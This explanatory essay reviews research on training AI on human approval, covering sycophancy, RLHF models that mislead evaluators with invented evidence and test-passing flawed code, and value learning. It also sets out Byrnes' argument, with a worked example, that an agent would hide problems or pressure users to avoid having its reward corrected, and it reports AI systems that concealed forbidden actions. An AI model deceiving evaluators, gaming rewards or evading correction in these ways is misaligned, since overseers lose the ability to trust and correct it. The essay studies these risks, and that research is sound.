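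Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem. The model trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored no worse than the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

These experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but they don't measure how many real users would reward harmful advice. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. They also note that paid evaluators are harder to target than users, because a model normally knows nothing about the individual evaluator.

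### Wrong answers that look right

Even so, a model may learn what convinces evaluators in general. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with human evaluators, who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The evaluators saw outputs from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, without knowing which were which.

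The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, compared with 41% before. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The models had learned to invent convincing evidence and to write tangled code that still passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise wasn't due to less effort.

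A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

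The reviewers repeated one version of the reading task with full texts, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened texts but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

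In the original reading task, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so the model could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about what may happen when a task is too hard for the learner to do and for the judge to check.

### How sycophantic current models are

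*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the people did (49% in the version published in *Science* in 2026). One set of requests came from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models told these posters they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

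In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to be. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward sycophancy, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

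However, sycophancy doesn't seem to be getting steadily worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) told 102 models, including leading ones available in September 2026, which way a user was leaning on a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no significant upward trend after 2024.

They also had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This is consistent with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a typical amount of sycophancy with much less. People may like roughly the amount they get from current models.

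The effects on decisions were milder than most experts had predicted. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because its answers contained useful information as well as support. The more sycophantic version did not significantly change the gap.

Giving a model more information about a user can make it more sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This measure excluded agreement with users who were right.

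### How much of it comes from approval

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval makes sycophancy worse. In an idealized version of the training, the probability of an answer becomes

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(k × R)

P₀ is the probability before training, R is the reward model's score, and k measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and before training the model agrees with it 20% of the time. If agreeing scores 1 point more than correcting the user, the model agrees 40% of the time after training at k = 1, 65% at k = 2 and 93% at k = 4. If correcting the user scores 1 point more, agreement falls to about 3% at k = 2.

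Whether sycophancy becomes more or less common therefore depends on whether answers that agree with the user's mistake score higher than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues scored both kinds with publicly available reward models, and the answers that agreed got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

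People only slightly prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 36% of pairs and less agreeable in 25%. In another, which sampled people in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. A reward model could still learn from such cases that agreement is good in general, much as a robot can learn to reach beside a bowl, rather than for the cup, because the cup always stood there.

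Models may already have much of their sycophancy before anyone trains them on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three openly documented models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

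*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval, one of the three measures, varies both when a user objects and how strongly, which makes it hard to tell what causes a model to give in. But the other two measures gave similar results, so approval probably isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models.

Training on human approval has also done a lot of good. It produced a simulated robot that could do a backflip nobody could specify, and it turned programs that continue text into assistants that people want to use. In the corrected reading task, the gain from 49% to 72% came from a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences, even though those preferences don't measure accuracy directly. If a learner can do the task and the judge can see enough to recognize good work, the easiest way to earn approval is often to do the task well. Most of the remedies are meant to keep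 training within those conditions or to limit the damage outside them.

### Judging advice by how it turned out

One remedy is to ask for approval later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot that learned from customers' ratings. A customer who wants an 8K television will be pleased to hear that one is available, and will find out only after buying it whether it really is 8K. Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbot to make false claims of this kind.

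Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some of those outcomes would harm people. In Liang and colleagues' method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator sees the simulation before giving a rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the television more favorably.

Language models were the evaluators during training. The researchers then had 200 people use the resulting chatbots. Ratings are out of 5. The outcome for a customer is scored −1 if they buy a product that doesn't meet their requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

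| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, so a company that looked only at those would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

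This is strong evidence for choices whose results are clear and arrive soon. The effects of career advice would be much harder to simulate because they unfold in many stages, a limitation Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The later rating can also miss some failures. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so their ratings couldn't show that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

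### Helping the judge, or doubting the approval

Evaluators judge better when they have the information they need. In the corrected reading task, most of the improvement depended on giving the full text to both the model and its judge. But each training run took eight high-end processors about three days, and people need more time as well. The programming evaluators show that extra effort doesn't help much if it goes into tests the model has learned to pass.

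Other AI systems can help people check an answer by criticizing it, writing tests for it or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors. Williams and colleagues tried a simpler aid, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, and this often reduced the harm. But in the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying about its bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all, as in the airline ticket calculation.

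A learner could also treat approval as evidence about its work. If users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time both when the ticket is real and when they only believe it is, a thumbs-up is no evidence of whether the booking succeeded, and the learner should ignore it on that point. It can still learn from approval of things the user can check, such as the departure time.

This would remove the reward for lying without any extra work from the user. But the learner would need a model of the teacher that accounts for what each user can see, and it could exploit errors in that model too. The virtual dogs that treated praise as evidence learned to go into the house, but their teachers could see everything they did, so that experiment didn't test whether the approach prevents concealment.

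### Rewards that flattery can't change

OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have limited sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. Wen and colleagues also found that models rewarded for correct answers became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Such rewards work well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but most advice cannot be checked against a known correct answer.

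Training a model with automatically checked answers may not stop it from telling users what they want to hear in other situations. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics doesn't teach a model to disagree with someone about politics. OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, was trained with automatically checked answers in its final stage. During that stage, its score on a test of how often it echoed users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

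In simulations by Williams and colleagues, adding fixed examples of good behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a developer think the problem had gone away.

Training a model with an AI judge instead of human approval can still produce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose written criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen rather than how often it does.

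### Stopping before the score stops meaning anything

Developers can also limit how hard they train on a reward, because a reward model that is reliable for typical answers may be badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 1 point. Answers that agree with the user's mistake score 0, except for one in a hundred that is charming enough to score 5, so agreeing scores far less on average. If a model starts by agreeing 20% of the time, training with strength k = 1 lowers that to about 19%, while k = 2 raises it to 88%, because the charming answers then make up most of its output.

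Stopping early therefore avoids some failures but also gives up improvements. Stronger selection generally made answers more truthful on the 60–70% of prompts where the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested didn't favour agreement. A developer also can't easily tell in advance where the turning point lies.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower limit that subtracts points only when the model agrees with a false claim. In the example where agreeing scored 1 point more than correcting the user, a 1-point penalty would keep agreement at 20% however strongly the model was optimized for the score. They prove that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. The penalty wouldn't remove sycophancy the model had already learned by imitating text, and they haven't tested the whole method in training. It also needs a program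 to detect agreement, and a model trained against that program could learn to agree in ways it misses, such as by mentioning only the facts that support the user.

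## From taught tasks to human values

A robot that has learned to carry cups around a rug knows one wish of one person. Value learning needs a machine that knows what people value in general and acts on it. The hope of getting there by teaching rests on an argument with four premises:

1. People can't write down their values.
2. They can convey them by example, reaction and explanation, as they do with children.
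3. A learner that interprets these signals well will come to know the values.
4. It will also come to be moved by them.

Methods such as inverse reinforcement learning are mainly relevant to the third premise. If the fourth is false, teaching could produce a machine that understands people very well but doesn't care what happens to them.

### Written values

A written goal can fail from the start, as with the robot that hides crumbs under a newspaper, or it can fail later because the world changes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of American law, which once held that landowners controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, any farmer could have used this rule to stop airlines flying overhead. Congress made the airways public and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, presumably because landowners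 lost little that they cared about and everyone gained a new way to travel. A machine that knew only the old rule, and not why people wanted it, couldn't have made that judgement.

Even a written statement of values, such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, depends on what the model has already learned from people. A model can apply a word like "considerate" to cases the writer never thought of only because it has learned from a great deal of human writing what people count as considerate.

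Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning agents trained by reinforcement learning, expects the difficulty of writing down human values to return. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that reward functions are written in code, not natural language. A designer could have the code use a language model to interpret a goal written in words, but the agent could then exploit the language model's mistakes. So the premise still holds in the weaker form that people can't write their values down for a system that doesn't already know a lot about people.

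### How people pass values on

Adults seldom teach children values by listing them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms began to spread this way. Children also learn values from everyday customs. Sotala, drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, describes temples in Orissa, India, with zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. A child who grows up with such rules may later find the idea of sacredness self-evident without ever having heard an argument for it.

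People's explanations of their moral judgements are less reliable than they seem. Haidt told people a story about an adult brother and sister who secretly slept together once, using two kinds of contraception. Most people said at once that this was wrong, then gave reasons that didn't fit the story, such as the risk of birth defects. Haidt concluded that people usually reach a moral judgement first and construct the reasoning afterwards. A learner that accepted the stated reason would learn the wrong principle. It could test the reason by asking about a case with no risk of birth defects. Someone who still objects to that case was probably objecting to something else.

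Children may also be unusually good at learning rules, which weakens the comparison with them. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms that lead people to learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who don't. A machine without these mechanisms might learn only which behavior people punish, even with the same upbringing. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for rules, and argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. If so, an artificial learner may be at less of a disadvantage.

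### What a choice reveals

In a test called Less Is More, a child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and gets the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

Sotala uses this test to argue that values can't just be preferences in the economist's sense, where a preference is whatever rule turns a situation into a choice. Such a rule has no inner structure, so it can't represent a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it.

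Asking people helps, but their answers are also biased. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes considers someone who says "I'm going to quit smoking". They say it largely because of how they see themselves and how the words will sound to others. When they decide whether to smoke, the craving counts for more. People can therefore sincerely profess one thing and do another. Byrnes prefers to call what people profess their "values" and what drives their behaviour their "desires", and regards the choice as mostly a matter of definition. But an agent learning from people still has to decide which of the two to serve.

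Combining signals can help a learner infer a person's values. If someone smokes but says they want to quit and feels bad after each cigarette, the learner has good evidence that they value quitting, even though cravings keep them smoking. If someone claims to value friendship but is never troubled by letting friends down, Byrnes would conclude that they don't hold that value.

### What a value means and how much it counts

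Two people may choose differently because they rank the same values differently or because they understand those values differently. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. A *grounding* defines each value in a particular setting by scoring how well each option serves it. A *value system* is how one person combines these scores.

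In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway route that takes much less fuel. The example measures efficiency by travel time and sustainability by fuel use, so both scores are negative. The table adds a second driver, who weights efficiency more heavily.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double | Total if efficiency counts four times |
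|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.2 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −9.6 |

The first driver takes the highway, although efficiency matters more to them and the city route is more efficient. An observer who inferred the driver's top value from this choice would get it wrong. "Counts double" also means nothing without units, because measuring time differently would change the weights.

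The method first learns the grounding, one value at a time, from pairs of action sequences. Each pair comes with a number for how strongly one sequence beats the other on that value. The method needs this number, and not just which sequence is better, because a trade-off depends on how much of each value is at stake. It then observes an agent's behaviour and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on those values that would produce it.

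Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise has five possible actions, such as evacuating people or preparing equipment. Each action is scored on professionalism, which rewards good practice, and on proximity, which rewards saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Evacuating people scores highly on proximity unless nobody is left to save or the firefighter is incapacitated, but its professionalism score falls as the fire grows. The method recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave the two values to within about 0.002, and predicted more than 99% of their preferences between randomly chosen action sequences.

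The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The method reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but sometimes misjudged how much weight they gave each value. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time in this network often save fuel too, so different weights can explain the same trips. If the city opened a fast road that used a lot of fuel, the method might wrongly predict that this driver would hesitate to take it.

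These results show that the ranking of values can be learned when everyone agrees on what the values mean and acts only on them. The researchers supplied the list of values, and the agents were programs that chose by weighing them. For the second step, the method also had access to the agents' complete policies instead of a sample of their trips. Real people also act on needs and habits, and their weights may depend on context. For example, a driver may care more about sustainability in crowded neighbourhoods. Explicit weights still have a practical advantage over an unlabelled reward function, because a person can inspect them and object.

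### Informed preferences as the target

Cederborg and Oudeyer's standard of informed preferences works well for some of these cases. A three-year-old with a better grasp of the situation would want the five treats, whichever tray they pointed at. But the standard assumes there is an answer to what an informed person would want.

Sotala suggests that when someone thinks through a dilemma, the intuition that loses may become weaker. The order in which they consider dilemmas could then change their conclusions, even if they have the same information. Suppose a person's intuitions about loyalty, honesty and kindness have strengths of 6, 5 and 4, and an intuition loses 2 points whenever it loses a dilemma. If loyalty first beats honesty, honesty drops to 3 and then loses to kindness. If the person considers honesty and kindness first, honesty wins.

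Byrnes contrasts human reflection with mathematics, where the axioms settle what follows from them. When people reflect, they can change the rules they reason by. For example, someone may come to trust their gut feelings more and then judge later arguments differently. Byrnes also suspects that people would reach different conclusions because drives such as compassion and the wish for status vary in strength from person to person.

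This dependence on order is a more serious problem for a machine that is supposed to settle how everyone should live than for a household robot. If a teacher would want the gas turned off regardless of the order in which they considered things, the robot can act on that preference. If the order would change what the teacher wants, there may be no fact about their preference for the robot to discover, and it should leave the decision to them.

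Sotala sees this flexibility as an opportunity. If a person's values could develop in several ways, a machine might nudge the person towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided this is acceptable under their present values. Without that condition, the machine would be like the booking assistant that talks people out of their trips.

### Whose teaching counts

Informed preferences are defined by what the teacher considers relevant. If the teacher wouldn't care even after learning that the cleaning kept the neighbours awake, the neighbours' sleep doesn't count. One remedy is to treat everyone affected as a teacher, but then the learner has to combine their preferences.

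Suppose the two drivers from the table share a car. The first driver's weights for efficiency and sustainability are 2 and 1, and the second driver's are 4 and 1. Adding these gives 6 and 2, which favours the city. But weights of 20 and 10 would describe the first driver's choices just as well, and adding those to the second driver's weights gives 24 and 11, which favours the highway. The choices show how each driver ranks the routes but not how much one driver's wishes should count against the other's. The learner needs a rule for that, because observing more trips wouldn't settle it.

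The problem is worse if people disagree about what a value means. Fairness can mean a balance of give and take, or an equal division of work. An average of the two might satisfy neither side. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a shared meaning and acknowledge that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies. The method that reverses contrary judges takes the majority's side, so it would treat the minority's idea of fairness as a mistake.

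Sotala raises the more ambitious possibility that AI systems could look for a set of values that as many people as possible could agree on, and together direct the world's population towards it. This would end the disagreement by changing the people who disagree, some of whom would surely value not being changed.

### Knowing without caring

An AI agent could have a complete and undisputed account of human values and still not be motivated to act on them. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of a man called Ahmed who is standing in a queue. An observer can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds him being there, but this gives the observer a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Knowing what others want can also help someone harm them, as when hunters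 work out what an animal wants so that they can kill it.

The gap is easy to miss because most people want to fit in and be like those they admire. So seeing Ahmed in the queue gives them both information and a slight urge to join it.

A language model can understand human values without adopting them. A model that can describe what would comfort a grieving person has much of the knowledge it would need to exploit their grief. Some Claude models also knew their constitution's principles without fully adopting them.

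Chatbots are nevertheless usually kind, which Byrnes attributes to their early training. When the next letter in the training text is "a", a language model learns to output "a" in that context, so it comes to write as people do without any wish to imitate them. A person who sees someone skateboarding, by contrast, may take it up if they admire the skateboarder and avoid it if they despise them. Byrnes accepts a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it isn't faked, because the chatbot got its habits from people, but doesn't think this will hold for agents that learn mainly by reinforcement.

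The best reply in defence of teaching is that a designer can connect knowledge to action directly. In an assistance game, the assistant works towards whatever it believes the person wants, so nothing further has to make it care. This describes the design correctly, but a trained agent judges its plans by what it has learned to count as good, which can differ from what its designer rewarded, as with the agent that ran past the coin. Good behaviour in training doesn't rule this out. Byrnes warns that an agent that has learned to cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperation benefits it won't necessarily do so in the other 5%.

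### Values and valence

Several accounts of how people come to care about things rely on valence, the positive or negative quality of an experience or thought.

Sotala starts from the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. Food is a reward for a hungry animal, and the path to the food has value because it leads there. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that people have learned to associate with good or bad feelings in a similar way. For example, someone who is afraid of snakes and keeps refusing trips to the zoo may come to dread any occasion when somebody might suggest one. Some concepts keep their appeal after the original reward has gone, and people then value them for their own sake. A machine could learn a person's values by finding out what they find rewarding, mapping which concepts feel good or bad to them, and ranking outcomes accordingly.

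The brain has separate processes for wanting something and liking it. Sotala concentrates on liking because things people want without liking seem closer to compulsions than to values. The account is a sketch, and Sotala concedes that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own considered wishes and isn't yet specific enough to produce new predictions.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) compares two theories of valence. According to one, it is a command about an experience, either "more of this!" or "less of this!". Carruthers defends the other, that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism in evolutionary terms. Suppose a hiker feels calm because they haven't noticed a bear. If valence is only a command about experiences, and all decisions are based on valence, then people ultimately always seek experiences, and a machine might serve the hiker by keeping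 them calm. If valence represents how good or bad things are for the hiker, their calm misrepresents the situation, and the machine should warn them about the bear.

Carruthers also reports that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, and that the two don't form a single scale with a midpoint. A learner that represents a teacher's feelings as one number, with zero as neutral, therefore simplifies them.

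Alternatively, valence might produce values rather than represent them. What people call their values would then be the combined effect of many valence signals in the brain. Learning someone's values would become partly a neuroscience problem, and the learner might need fewer assumptions about how wishes lead to behaviour.

In Byrnes's version, the brain gives every thought a valence. If "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, the person probably gets up, and if it has negative valence, another thought replaces it. Thoughts that often occur together come to share their valence, but all valence originates in innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. A teacher's explanations could then extend what a learner already cares about, but couldn't make a learner who cared about nothing start to care. Someone who insists that trousers need an even number of belt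 loops, because an odd number would be bad, gives the listener no reason to care. But an argument that a policy will bring justice to the oppressed can succeed, because justice already appeals to the listener.

A common objection is that values lie at a higher level than good and bad feelings. Many people would refuse to press a button that gave them heroin, however good it would feel, and some addicts even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. A machine that maximized good feelings would press the button for them anyway.

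Defenders of valence can reply that a person refuses the drug because the thought of becoming an addict feels bad now. That explains the refusal, but the learner still has to know whether to go by the thought of the drug or the thought of needing it, since both have a valence. Sotala would have the machine check whether its plan fits the person's values, including any plan to alter their brain. This also requires knowing which reactions are the person's values. Byrnes compares valence to atoms, since bacteria are made of atoms but someone who understands atoms still has most of biology to learn.

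### A reward that adapts to the user

Whether a taught agent would care became a public dispute in 2025. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, predicted that agents would soon learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They think human judgement limits agents when people give it before seeing the results. For example, an expert who approves of a cake recipe gives the agent an opinion of the recipe, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of signal "grounded". Other examples are exam results and heart rate.

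No single signal of this kind is a safe goal, so they propose a reward function that adapts to the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might be

reward = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent tries to increase this reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the weights. If the user is walking a lot but complains of tiredness, w₂ might rise. A little human feedback could therefore guide a lot of independent learning. Silver and Sutton argue that this could also correct dangerous goals. If an agent began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and add that it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

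*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when they conflict. For instance, taking more steps can leave less time for sleep.

Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind are probably coming but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Adjusting the weights wouldn't help if every combination would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible.

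A capable agent would also foresee the adjustment. Suppose it earns 10 points a day, and a complaint on day 10 would change its behaviour so that it earned only 2 points a day by its present standard. Over 100 days, it would earn 10 × 10 + 90 × 2 = 280 points if it allowed the complaint. If it hid the problem instead, and doing so lowered its score by 1 point a day, it would earn 100 × 9 = 900 points.

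The agent wouldn't have this reason to hide the problem if its real goal were the user's satisfaction and the weights were only a means to it. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that their scheme can be understood this way. But the agent could then gain by pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction.

An action-signaling learner could in principle avoid both difficulties. A forced report is worthless to it as long as its teacher model recognizes that the report was forced. Byrnes expects that putting another learning algorithm inside the reward function would only change the form of the cheating, and offers to find the flaw in any design that someone writes out in detail. Byrnes hasn't proved that every such design fails, and thinks a solution probably exists, but Silver and Sutton's sketch isn't detailed enough to be tested this way.

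Today's agents fall between the two cases. They start as language models, with habits learned from people, and then go through increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. In 2025, Byrnes saw small but growing signs of callous behaviour from this later training, but expected companies to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without new ideas. In late 2026, Lindsey was still describing AI systems that had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This suggests Byrnes was too optimistic about such systems, though it doesn't show which part of their training was responsible.

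### Approval when nobody is watching

Praise can teach a child norms only because the child finds approval rewarding. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives that make empathy and following norms appealing in themselves, and argues that Silver and Sutton's agents would lack these drives. Even if such an agent were raised like a child, it might learn to behave well only when doing so benefits it.

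One of these drives is to feel liked or admired. Byrnes has since called this kind of reward in people "approval reward". A person with approval reward enjoys approval for its own sake, as people enjoy play, whereas a purely calculating agent would seek it only when it brought some advantage. Such a person may feel ashamed of a plan even if nobody would ever discover it.

The learner that kept reaching green squares after its caregiver left had something similar, because it still predicted the caregiver's reward. But that prediction covered only the learner's actions. Byrnes thinks the human reward system also responds to what a person is thinking, which would explain the shame about a secret plan. An artificial version would have to read the agent's plans as well as its behaviour, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the human version works. In December 2025 Byrnes called for a research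 field on designing reward functions, and in February 2026 was still arguing that people should expect a superintelligent AI to be ruthless.

Copying approval reward into an agent wouldn't determine which values it adopted. Byrnes notes that a mafioso may be proud of his immorality, and the people he wants to impress may well admire it. Approval can also keep a norm going without explaining why people began to enforce it. That may have required something else, such as sympathy for a victim. If a machine wanted approval for its own sake, its values would depend heavily on whose approval it wanted. If those people praised a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, the chatbot could come to take pride in answering them.
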